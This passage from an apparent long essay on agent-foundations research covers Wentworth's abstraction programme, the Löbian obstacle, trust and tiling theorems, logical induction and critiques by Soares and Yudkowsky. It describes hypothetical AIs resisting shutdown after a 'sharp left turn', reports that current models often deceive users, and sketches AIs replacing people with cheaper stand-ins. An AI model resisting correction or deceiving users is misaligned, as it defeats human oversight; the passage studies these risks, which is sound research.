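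Wentworth accepted that MIRI's researchers had a general theory in mind, but denied that finding it had been their main aim. He asked what each of their results would imply about *E. coli*. Logical induction, for example, would probably apply to a bacterium but add little to what older theorems already implied about it. It was mainly of interest for problems of reflection, and Wentworth did not think someone looking for a general theory would concentrate so heavily on those problems.

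Garrabrant then suggested that they might really disagree about how central reflection is to agency, with MIRI more focused on the narrower class of reflective agents. He also proposed that Wentworth treat MIRI's lack of progress as if it had worked on exactly Wentworth's problem for at least half as long. Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible researchers on the subject over ten years, or 40 researcher-years, which the discount reduces to about 20. He didn't consider this strong evidence, and he expected the subject to get much more attention over the next decade. Wentworth accepted the whole comparison.

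Wentworth also wrote that if he had expected reflection to be the "taut constraint", the one that limits progress, he would have followed a path much closer to MIRI's. The two programmes therefore differ mainly because he and MIRI made different predictions about which problem is hardest. He admitted that on an outside view, the impossibility results in logic favour MIRI's prediction. But he expected reflection to make more sense once researchers understood how a small map can support reliable reasoning, how counterfactuals arise from such a map, and how the boundary between agent and environment emerges.

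Garrabrant agreed that progress on abstraction would have huge consequences for how he thought about reflection. He also accepted that one could probably understand a bacterium without fully understanding a human, but not the reverse. He wasn't sure, though, that even *E. coli* lacks reflection. Its behaviour looks like the result of a search for actions that would be good if that same search produced them. If that description is right, Wentworth's simplest example already includes a little of the reflection he hoped to postpone.

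### The Löbian obstacle

The most famous impossibility result about trust between agents comes from Löb's theorem. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to hand control to a faster successor that uses the same rule and the same system. The argument goes as follows:

1. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
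2. The parent can't foresee which actions those will be, because the successor will be able to find proofs that the parent cannot. It therefore needs a general guarantee that, for every action, if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe.
3. According to Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove P.
4. So if T could prove the general guarantee, it could also prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates and flooding the valley.
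5. If T is reliable, it cannot prove that, so it cannot prove the guarantee either.

The parent can still approve any action it has proved safe itself, but then it gains little from a more capable successor. It can also approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. That successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

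A perfect definition of "copy" would add almost nothing here, because the difficulty comes from the parent's knowledge that both programs use the same system.

The definition would matter to a physical machine, which would need to know whether the device that came out of the factory is its successor. But the obstacle would arise only after the machine had answered that question.

Wentworth's better reply is that real agents don't act on formal proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, partly support him. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that agents using probabilities might find it much easier to trust themselves, though Armstrong had not shown that they do.

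### Trust without proof

Demski and colleagues set out to show it for agents that follow updateless decision theory. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. The two agents can be the same machine at different times, a person and an AI, or an AI and the person who wants to correct it.

Their easiest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, covering every situation it might meet. They assume the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then another policy that produces the same behavior without the rewriting. The two have the same payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

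The paper calls this result unsatisfying. An agent that has already chosen every future action doesn't have to trust a later self to decide anything. In real cases the later agent knows more and thinks further, so the earlier agent can't predict the later one's choices and has to trust it on more general grounds.

They therefore turned to an agent that makes each choice separately, when it comes up. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability q, then red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is above 2/3, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10, and it would have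 reason to rewrite itself.

The main theorem gives conditions under which an agent of this kind does not want to rewrite itself. One condition rules out coordination failures like the one with the buttons. Another limits each self-modification to changing one future response. The agent has to know what rule it will use to choose, but not which action the rule will select. This is an advance on the proof-based version because the agent trusts choices it cannot foresee.

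The most demanding condition requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its future choice will be before knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own probabilities, which can bring back paradoxes of self-reference. Demski and colleagues trace both weaknesses to the difficulty of reasoning about oneself with limited computing power.

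*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, replaces perfect knowledge of the choice's value with an estimate that improves through experience. Its main result is that the average error shrinks towards zero, and so does the agent's average preference for rewriting itself. Demski's dynamic picture requires this type of guarantee, which covers the long run rather than any particular decision. But the result assumes that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choices in others, which excludes the correlations that make copies interesting. The paper offers two alternatives to this assumption: a different condition on how the choices affect each other's value, or a requirement that the agent explore. Exploration can mislead an agent whose behaviour others predict, as it misled the security guard who stole only at random.

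This research continues. In his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski writes that Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by allowing different instances of an updateless agent to communicate.

None of these results relies on a theory of abstraction, and the remaining difficulties are mostly about coordination and limited computation. But the mathematics assumes a fixed list of observations and actions, and a later agent that shares the earlier one's utility function. Two agents with different models of the world would first have to translate their goals between those models, which is a problem of abstraction. Wentworth's work could therefore be needed to apply such a theorem to real systems, even if it contributes nothing to the proof.

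### Logical induction

Both sides can cite logical induction as support. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. If that probability is 50%, the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

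Suppose a trader notices that about a tenth of the digits of pi are sevens. If the market keeps pricing statements like "the billionth digit of pi is 7" at 30 cents, the trader can make money by selling, so the price has to fall towards 10 cents. The market therefore reaches sensible probabilities long before it can calculate the digits.

The same condition deals with self-reference. Suppose that each day the market prices the statement "My price today is below 50 cents." If the price is clearly below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders profit by buying, and if it is clearly above, the statement is false and they profit by selling. The price of such statements therefore approaches 50 cents over time. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), a logical inductor learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs while avoiding the standard paradoxes.

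The trading condition does not mention self-reference, and Demski himself called the result a successful example of getting good self-referential properties after other desirable properties were in place. He told Wentworth that research on abstraction could work out the same way. His other example was the philosopher Hartry Field, who studied the sorites paradox (how many grains of sand make a heap?), developed a logic of vagueness from it, and arrived at a theory of self-referential truth. These examples are good evidence for Wentworth's strategy, because they show that researchers can sometimes solve problems of self-reference by working on something else.

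But both solutions required major changes to the theory the researchers started with. Field gave up classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Logical induction replaces ordinary Bayesian probability, which requires beliefs to be consistent at every moment, with a theory that allows inconsistent beliefs on any given day and guarantees only that they improve over time. This supports Demski's claim that self-reference may change what a belief is, and his view that agents should be studied as they learn.

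Later work by Demski and colleagues complicates this a little. They describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that adds further consistency requirements, so the inductor's changes of belief can again be interpreted as Bayesian updates. This fits Wentworth's expectation that the right theory will still look like probability.

Handling self-reference well also did not solve the problem of how an agent should choose. In 2019 Demski noted that logical inductors did not have great decision-theoretic properties, and in 2025 he and his co-authors reported that logical inductors still could not support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent would be bound by commitments it made before it had thought about them. A theory can therefore give an agent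 excellent beliefs, including beliefs about itself, without giving it a good way to act on them.

### Agents that predict themselves

Other recent work adds self-reference to an existing theory of agents that stand outside the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried the most direct change to AIXI, requiring each program the agent considers to account for the agent's actions as well as its observations.

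The change damages the agent's ability to learn even in a trivial world where each observation repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match its action. This happens because AIXI is harder to compute than any of the programs it considers, so none of them correctly explains AIXI's own behaviour.

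This result is a reason for caution about extending a finished theory to cover self-reference, but it has two limits. An adversary chooses the troublesome actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose them itself. A standard correction to the probabilities also restores learning in worlds without randomness.

Reflective oracles remove the problem, because an agent that uses one is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. They also solve a problem from game theory. A Bayesian learner can discover the truth only if it gave the truth some probability at the start. If two such learners play each other, each must therefore give some probability to the strategy that the other will find best. Adding a missing strategy to those one player considers changes that player's beliefs and therefore its own best strategy, which may be missing from those the other player considers,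 and this can go on forever.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes a solution that appeared in an earlier form in 2016. It uses a reflective oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. Players using suitable strategies from this set come close to a Nash equilibrium even if they initially know neither the game nor their opponents. However, all the players consult the same oracle, so the theory assumes some of the agreement that real agents would have to reach themselves.

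In 2019 Wentworth listed this problem among those that his basic questions about maps would directly address. The solution came instead from tools made for self-reference, which supports Demski's view. But the solution applies to players with unlimited computing power, who don't need small maps. An ordinary computer can approximate the oracle with answers that eventually settle, but it can never tell how close its current answers are. Wentworth had ruled out oracles in his 2019 post because he wanted a theory that real agents could use.

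Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and make self-prediction the basis of the theory. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

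Fallenstein and colleagues' agents can also reason consistently about one another, but they would defect in the same game because they use causal decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues' agents instead reason in line with evidential decision theory. Including self-reference from the start therefore does not settle how an agent should choose, just as an accurate description of the copies did not.

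Meulemans and colleagues also give a reason for such agents to expect others to resemble them. Like AIXI, the agents give more weight to simpler worlds, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The paper measures similarity by how much shorter a joint description of the two programs is than separate ones. This is close to Wentworth's question about what information the parts of a system share, and it has the same weakness, since two programs can share a lot of code that has nothing to do with the choice. An agent that can watch the other play many times will learn which similarities matter, but one that meets it only once needs another way to identify them.

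## The objection that the hard part of alignment lies elsewhere

Demski and Wentworth disagree about the order in which to build a theory of agents, but Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI doubt that even a finished theory of abstraction would solve most of the alignment problem. Soares thinks the hard part is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all. Yudkowsky agrees and adds that an AI is least likely to share the concepts that people most want it to have.

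### Aiming a capable mind

Soares wrote in 2022 that it is harder to work out how to aim an advanced AI than where to aim it. He considers aiming an AI a normal scientific problem, about as difficult as others that people have solved, and is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody is working on it. His central claim is that an AI's abilities will carry over to situations far from its training better than its good behaviour will.

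His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, and this gave them hunger and a sex drive. It could not give them the goal of passing on their genes, because they could not yet reason about genes. Humans later reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. They also became clever enough to understand the goal, but they did not adopt it, and they invented contraception.

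Soares also imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine its Minecraft world. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training, a change Soares calls the "sharp left turn". The AI still avoids fooling itself, as it was trained to, but its training to accept shutdown fails because a good planner can see that shutdown would interfere with almost any goal.

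Soares argues that an AI can learn to reason well without acquiring the right goal. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so an AI that reasons badly keeps failing until it improves. He compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many directions. But systems that reason well can still differ in what they are trying to achieve. An AI that pursues the wrong goal and achieves it has not failed by its own standards, so its success does nothing to correct the goal.

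Other researchers found this scenario less likely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Another commenter objected that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, by shaping the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, which then formed those goals through experience. On this view, AI training is better compared to the way a person's experiences form their values. This is a reasonable objection to the analogy, but it does not answer the argument about the free parameter, which doesn't depend on evolution.

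### The imagined exchange with Wentworth

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares assessed other people's research through short imaginary conversations with them, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their proposals. He thought most of the proposals, though not Wentworth's, avoided the hard problem or assumed it away.

The imaginary Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format, and that this format is a fairly objective fact about the world. Someone who mastered it could understand an AI's concepts and perhaps select the ones the AI should optimize for. He calls this a big chunk of the problem, but not all of it. Soares replies that the proposal does attack the problem, and would address it if it worked as intended. He likes that it applies to an AI whose abilities have already taken off, and that it aims to identify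 the AI's concepts in a way that still works when the AI's picture of the world changes.

Soares, who reviewed the mathematics in detail in 2023, doubts that Wentworth's work on abstraction will succeed. He thinks Wentworth is wrong to expect that understanding why some concepts are objective would let people understand an alien mind's concepts. He also says that identifying the concepts is only "step one", because people would still have to robustly direct the AI's motivations at the content of a particular concept.

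Soares's favourite example separates these two steps. The goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice, so the target is about as easy to define as it could be. The AI also doesn't need to be corrigible. Soares wrote that people still had basically no idea how to build such a machine. They could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expected it to end up pursuing some other goal once it became capable enough.

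Now suppose the designers also have a complete theory of abstraction. They can find the AI's concept of diamond and keep track of it when the AI revises its model of physics. This solves the part of the task that belongs to the pointers problem. They still have to make the AI pursue diamonds and keep it doing so as it becomes more capable. The theory would give them a valuable way to check whether the AI was planning around diamonds or around something that merely resembled them in training, but if they found an error, they might still not know how to fix it.

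In the comments on Soares's post, Wentworth said he had not given up most of this work to study human values, as the imaginary version of him had. He was mostly working out how cognitive systems represent abstractions and how those representations correspond to structures in the environment. He wanted claims he could test on many existing systems, with theorems showing that the claims extend to new kinds of systems, and remarked that this looked like a much more ambitious version of interpretability.

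Soares also worries that an AI might acquire most of its important concepts after researchers have calibrated their interpretability tools. He imagines someone scanning the brains of our ancestors throughout evolution. The scans decode the visual cortex well for millions of years, until the animals invent language and abstract mathematics and the old tools can't interpret the new thoughts. Wentworth replied that interpretability must carry over when the architecture changes and when the AI revises its concepts while running, and that his theorems are meant to make this possible.

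Soares's later essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives another reason to want theorems. He argues that some parts of an AI's design will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. That favours general results over tools that happen to work on today's networks. But he also argues that most research that helps people aim AIs probably helps them build more powerful ones sooner. A good theory of how minds form concepts could easily have this effect.

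In a 2022 post, Soares names three conditions under which interpretability alone would solve the hard problems. The tools must still work on fairly difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the AI's architecture must turn out to be especially easy to aim at a chosen concept, and the tools must give people a deep enough understanding to do the aiming. Wentworth's theory bears directly on the first condition and would help with the third. It has much less to do with the second, which depends on how the AI's motivations are built.

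### Whether there is a goal to replace

Wentworth's plan to retarget the search means replacing one goal inside the AI with another, so it needs an AI whose goal is separate from its other parts, or something close to that. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable…”* (2023), Soares says the first advanced AIs won't have a clearly separate goal by default. He expects a mess of interconnected parts whose eventual behaviour depends on how the AI reflects and resolves the tensions among them. He thinks giving it even a rough "goal slot" that stays stable under reflection would require mastery of how minds work.

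Soares's hard part is connected to MIRI's old puzzles, because an AI that resolves its own inner conflicts is rewriting itself, and predicting the result requires knowing which goals survive self-modification. A theory of abstraction can help determine whether the AI has the same goal before and after the change, but why the AI would keep that goal is a separate question.

Commenters on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* argued about this using humans as a test case. One critic imagined a talented person who will spend 50 years alone on a well-supplied island, and asked whether some simple edit to this person's brain would make them spend much of that time on one particular problem in algebraic number theory.

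At some point, the person will wonder why they are working on this problem. Removing their ability to ask such questions would probably ruin the research too, since a good mathematician has to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing. The editor could plant a false memory of a promised reward, but if a promise is enough to keep the person working, the editor could offer a real reward instead. Making the person fascinated by the problem might work for a topic they already know well, but is much harder for one they have never encountered.

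Another commenter was more hopeful. People can easily imagine having a quite different goal and plan for it, and these plans are not much worse than their usual ones. People also solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones, so their planning process must constantly switch targets. Someone with access to that process might be able to redirect it.

The critic accepted this for periods of about ten minutes. After several hours of searching, the critic had not found a lasting edit but had become somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided that losing around nine-tenths of the person's effort was acceptable. So Wentworth's plan looks most plausible for short, bounded tasks and least plausible for an AI that must serve the same goal through years of learning, which is the case Soares is worried about. The example is only suggestive, since an AI's planning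 might be more or less cleanly organized than a human's.

### The disagreement as Wentworth saw it

Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looked for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's conclusions. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

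Wentworth thought a 99% chance of catastrophe would be entirely reasonable if the hypothesis were false. If nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into an AI's own terms, the AI cannot be given human values or follow instructions as people mean them. Interpretability would produce only rough correlations. An AI that cared about keeping "humans" alive would care about its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that fitted it but took fewer resources. Corrigibility would be possible only if it was so natural that even a very alien mind had it. Wentworth thought there was about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right on this point.

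A reader asked how an AI could fail to have human concepts when language models can obviously discuss them. Wentworth answered with an extreme example, an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains people as patterns in the fields, and it can work out which sounds from its speaker will lead to which results. It could therefore hold a conversation or pass an exam without thinking in terms of people, companies or exam questions.

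Suppose an AI's owners tell it to improve their company in a way they would accept. One reader thought the AI could just predict whether a human would call a given plan acceptable. Wentworth replied that the AI's goal is still expressed in the AI's terms, so its idea of "the company" or "accept" may differ from the owners' in unfamiliar situations. Another participant said the difference would appear when no human is there to approve each plan. While a human is there, the AI can predict a real person's reaction. Otherwise, "would a human accept this?" refers to some stand-in the AI learned in training, which matched human reactions then but need not match them in cases no human ever judged.

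Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and doesn't expect real AIs to work like this. But the example does show that being able to predict people, even perfectly, is not enough for alignment. Alignment depends on whether the concepts the AI uses to state its goals include human ones.

### Concepts that depend on who holds them

Yudkowsky replied the next day with a less sweeping position than the one Wentworth had described. He expected an AI to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in it. He expected more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and much more in "reflective" concepts, which mix facts about the world with facts about the mind that holds them.

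His example was "easy to understand". How easy a textbook is to understand depends on the reader as well as the book. An AI that never experiences effort might lack this concept, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky wrote that corrigibility and human values are both "heavily reflective concepts", and that people usually fail to notice this because they treat the concept's boundary as if it were part of the world.

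Unlike "what I would want on reflection", "tree" refers to the same objects whoever the observer is, because even Wentworth's alien could find the pattern it refers to.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, start with the same values. On a scale of ten, both give a strength of 8 to the judgement that scientists may use pigs but not people in painful medical experiments, and a strength of 6 to the principle that equal pain always matters equally. Then they learn that pigs would suffer as much as people would, so the judgement and the principle conflict. Ana settles such conflicts by keeping the view she holds more strongly, so she continues to approve of the experiments. Ben settles them by keeping the more general view, so he comes to oppose the experiments.

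Two agents who start with the same values can still want different things on reflection if they resolve conflicts differently, because the result depends on how they revise their views as well as on the views themselves. An AI that resolved conflicts in a third way would reach its own conclusions and could correctly call them what it wants on reflection. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy* also uses the example of experiments on pigs to argue that there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to new cases. People may care about a way of extending them because it is their own, even if they can't say what it is.

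An AI could avoid part of this problem by using a different concept, "what Ana would want on reflection", which is a fact about Ana that stays the same whoever is thinking about it. One commenter argued that an AI that predicts people will probably need such concepts. For example, an adult who watches a young cousin grow up can often foresee what the cousin will come to care about. Likewise, a teacher can better predict students' mistakes in a mathematics problem by knowing the right answer.

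This is a good reply, but it works better for Ana's present values than for her reflective ones. Her present values show up in what she says, buys, regrets and argues about, so an observer can learn them from many separate sources. That is close to what Wentworth and Lorell require of a natural latent. Her reflective values are the result of a process that has mostly not happened, so it has left only scattered traces. An AI also needs to model only the next few steps of that process to predict her behaviour next year.

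So a theory of concepts that covers this case must specify how to summarize a process of reasoning and when two such processes count as the same. Wentworth had hoped to understand abstraction first and reflection later, but for this target, reflection is already part of the concept he needs to define. This difficulty is separate from the Löbian obstacle, since it doesn't involve proving anything about a successor, but it supports Demski's suspicion that reflection is hard to postpone.

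### Wentworth's replies

Yudkowsky also doubted that machine-learning methods could robustly point an AI in any direction its builders chose, even if a reasonably simple translation of their goal existed. He guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this point. Wentworth replied that he did not expect them to do so either. He placed his hopes in techniques such as retargeting the search, and he expected about one more advance as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, before AI took off. Both therefore agree with Soares that ordinary training does not solve the problem of aiming an AI.

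Around the end of 2025, Wentworth found it obvious that an AI would not use the concept "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way humans do, but he thought it might still have the human version as a tool for predicting humans. People could then use that concept for alignment, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it automatically.

He also said that he would first use a powerful AI for science and engineering, such as running computer emulations of human minds. These uses should not require many reflective concepts, and he usually doesn't imagine giving the instructions in ordinary language. Soares similarly recommends giving the first advanced AIs simple, limited goals that end the immediate danger, and leaving the question of what humanity should ultimately want to a later process. If they are right, the first systems don't have to understand what anyone would want on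 reflection, but they do have to be safe while carrying out limited tasks, so corrigibility becomes more important.

Wentworth had come to think that corrigibility might not be a reflective concept. Yudkowsky identifies it by asking how an error-prone AI would want another AI that it builds to behave. The behaviour that answers this question may not be reflective, even though the question is very reflective. For example, the phrase "whatever my doctor would prescribe if she knew my symptoms" refers to a doctor's reasoning, but the drug it picks out may be penicillin, which a chemist can describe without mentioning doctors.

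*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proposes what the behaviour might be. Suppose someone wants only to bake a chocolate cake and needs cocoa powder. The cake is a terminal goal, which the baker wants for its own sake, and the cocoa is an instrumental goal, which the baker wants only for the cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts before the cake is baked, the cocoa is useless. Fetching the cocoa therefore comes with an unstated requirement not to wreck the oven, break the eggs or spill the milk.

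A restaurant chef who wants the business to succeed doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so while making today's cake, the chef should avoid wasting anything that other dishes might need. Other chefs are working too, so the chef should put the eggs back where the others will look for them, or tell them where the eggs are. Avoiding damage to other plans, behaving predictably and keeping others informed all resemble corrigibility, and here they all follow from the chef's aim of making the business succeed.

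Wentworth and Lorell then suggest building an AI that has only instrumental goals of this kind and no terminal goal. Almost every plan needs resources such as clean plates, counter space and money. An AI that avoided interfering with such widely useful things would stay out of the way of most people's plans.

A critic in the comments pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. The critic saw no reason why an AI that cooperates in this way would respect people with other aims, and predicted that it would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth and Lorell instead rely on constraints that are the same for many different goals. These would let the AI build batteries only where this didn't obstruct other plans, and would require it to let others use them. The critic found this version more promising, but still worried that the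 constraints could paralyse the AI, since almost any action gets in the way of someone's plans. An ordinary corrigible AI can ask the person it works for what to do, but this one may not have such a person.

The proposal is the best available answer to Yudkowsky on this point, because the cake example defines the constraints by what plans need rather than by how the planner thinks. But it is still an informal sketch. It leaves stating the constraints precisely to future work, and nobody has shown that they are the same across many kinds of goals. Soares would say that even if they are, someone still has to make an AI obey them.

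Corrigibility may also be achievable without finding a natural concept of it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes how to convert nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels, without loss of performance. The method uses predictions of the reward the AI would receive if it could prevent updates without penalty. If this works for very capable systems, it would weaken the case that abstraction is a bottleneck for corrigibility, though someone would still have to define the channels and the original goal.

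### Love, humour and extrapolated values

A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* accepted that natural abstractions exist but made an exception for concepts that depend on the design of a particular mind. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for humans but much less so for AIs. An AI could learn to predict when people laugh without using humour as a category when no people are involved.

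The commenter thought that copying human concepts into an AI's goals would not be enough anyway. As people learn more and think harder, they extend their values to new cases in ways that depend on how their minds work. Unless the AI had a similar mind, it would need an indirect goal such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The commenter doubted that an AI would form this concept without being taught it, and could not see how to point the AI's search at it even if the AI had the concept.

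Another commenter stressed that having a concept is different from having a way to point at it. An AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to contain the concepts people care about, but making it act on them would be no easier. This is Soares's point about "step one" again. The extrapolated-values objection is therefore strongest against Wentworth's long-term aim of having AI learn human values. It is weaker against his revised plan, in which people choose a target only after looking inside the AI. If they find no good concept of love or extrapolated volition, they can look for corrigibility or some limited engineering goal. The revised plan fails only if every usable target depends on the mind that holds it, or if the AI can't be aimed at any of them.

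Natural abstraction could also fail if powerful AIs all converged on the same concepts, but not on ours. Another critic compared nineteenth-century doctors, who grouped illnesses by their symptoms, with an AI that has a detailed model of the immune system. The AI's categories might be the natural ones, and every sufficiently capable mind might use them. This would confirm Wentworth's hypothesis that different minds converge, but refute his further claim that they converge on human concepts. The AI could probably still recognize what the doctors meant by "fever", but finding their concept inside the AI would require a translation.

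Researchers could investigate much of this by experiment. Wentworth and Lorell propose training networks with different architectures on various kinds of data and comparing what they represent. If concepts such as "humour" or "effort" changed with the architecture while "tree" did not, the 2025 objection would be right. If "humour" and "effort" also stayed the same, the objection would look much weaker. The critics' claims are partly about which concepts different minds share, so the disagreement is a reason to study abstraction.

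Current language models are an imperfect test, because they learn from human writing. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Joe Carlsmith argues that this training plausibly gives AIs many humanlike representations. He says that AIs must learn very early what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations, and that natural selection had nothing comparable. He also notes that an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it. If he is right, the systems people are now building are less likely to have alien concepts. It does not follow that the physical world would lead any mind to the same concepts, or that an AI would keep them after learning far more than humans know.

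The 2026 exchange *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* shows how much informed people still disagree. The researcher davidad believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models learned a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. He thinks the most efficient way for a system to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, so alignment is much easier than he had believed. His interlocutor replied that neither humans nor AIs have found such an abstraction, because people's moral judgements fail outside familiar situations and models give contradictory answers when users rephrase a question.

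The two agreed that current models often deceive their users. Davidad compared a model to a student who has grasped differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. That comparison supports a distinction between having a concept and reliably acting on it, which is where Soares locates the difficulty. Davidad's evidence comes largely from long conversations with models. He said that question-and-answer tests do not capture the abstraction at all, and that a person with more than a thousand hours of experience might need about two hours to judge a new model. Others cannot easily check such judgements. A method for identifying the concept inside a network would provide much better evidence, and Wentworth wants to build that sort of tool.

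### What would change the critics' minds

Soares said in 2022 that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his prediction of a sharp left turn, as could AIs that passed certain levels of ability without such a turn. He could not specify the levels but hoped to recognize them when he saw them. A model that answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions would not reassure him, because he expects that before the turn. He acknowledged that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already arrived.

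Abstraction research could address Soares's doubts most directly with a version of the diamond problem. Researchers would find a network's concept of some physical thing, make the network pursue that thing, and then let the network learn until its understanding of physics changed. If it still pursued the same thing, they would have completed both the step Soares credits to Wentworth and the one he says is missing. Success in a small network would not prove that the method works on a mind more capable than its makers, but it would provide a kind of evidence that good answers to moral questions do not.

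Yudkowsky's comment suggests, without stating, what would answer his objections. He invited Wentworth to write out definitions of corrigibility or human values and look for the step where a boundary depends on the mind of whoever draws it. A precise definition of corrigibility without such a step would answer his objection about that concept, if researchers could then find the concept in AIs of very different designs. His other doubt would remain until someone showed that an AI could be pointed in a chosen direction and would stay pointed there.

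The 2025 critics asked for something more modest. The one who raised love and humour wanted a concrete plan for using natural latents to help people point an AI at a goal, or evidence that they would help. A believable description of an edit that would keep the mathematician at work for 50 years could persuade the critic who imagined the island.

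## How far the theory of abstraction has come

By 2025, Wentworth's research had produced two main mathematical results. The Telephone Theorem describes which information survives a long passage through a physical system. The theory of natural latents, which he developed with Lorell, describes which of one mind's concepts another mind is guaranteed to be able to recover. Neither result involves choice or self-reference.

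### Information at a distance

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares the whole physical world to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and it often comes out garbled. For example, a toaster's heat reaches a thermometer across the room only through layers of air, and each layer can pass on only what it received from the one before.

Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so the mutual information between the latest version and the original never rises. Since it also cannot fall below zero, it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing, so players late in the line pass on almost perfectly whatever information has not already been lost.

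Perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some feature of one layer always equals some feature of the next. For a box of gas, the layers can be snapshots at successive moments. Collisions scramble the molecules' individual motions but leave the energy, the number of molecules and the volume unchanged. Only those three quantities help predict the gas far in the future.

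The constraint may hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each copy, and so on. Each cut adds an independent error of about 1 mm. After 16 rounds there are 65,536 strings, and a typical one is off by 4 mm. But their average is off by only about 1 mm however long the process continues, because the errors largely cancel, so the information about the original is carried by the average and not by any single string.

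One commenter found the mathematics "pretty tautological". On this reading, the theorem shows only that one can predict the original from its probabilities given the latest layer, and that these probabilities eventually stop changing. It gives no method for finding the equivalent of a gas's energy or the strings' average in a system nobody has studied. It also concerns what distant layers reveal about a single original, so it would take a further argument to show that one small summary of a nearby object is enough for predictions about everything far away.

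Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's mathematics in 2023 and wrote out a full proof of the theorem. They pointed out that the theorem describes the information that survives over an infinite distance, whereas most useful concepts apply at moderate distances. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy. They also noted that the theorem does not show that the amount of surviving information is small, and a summary is useful because it is small.

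### Natural latents

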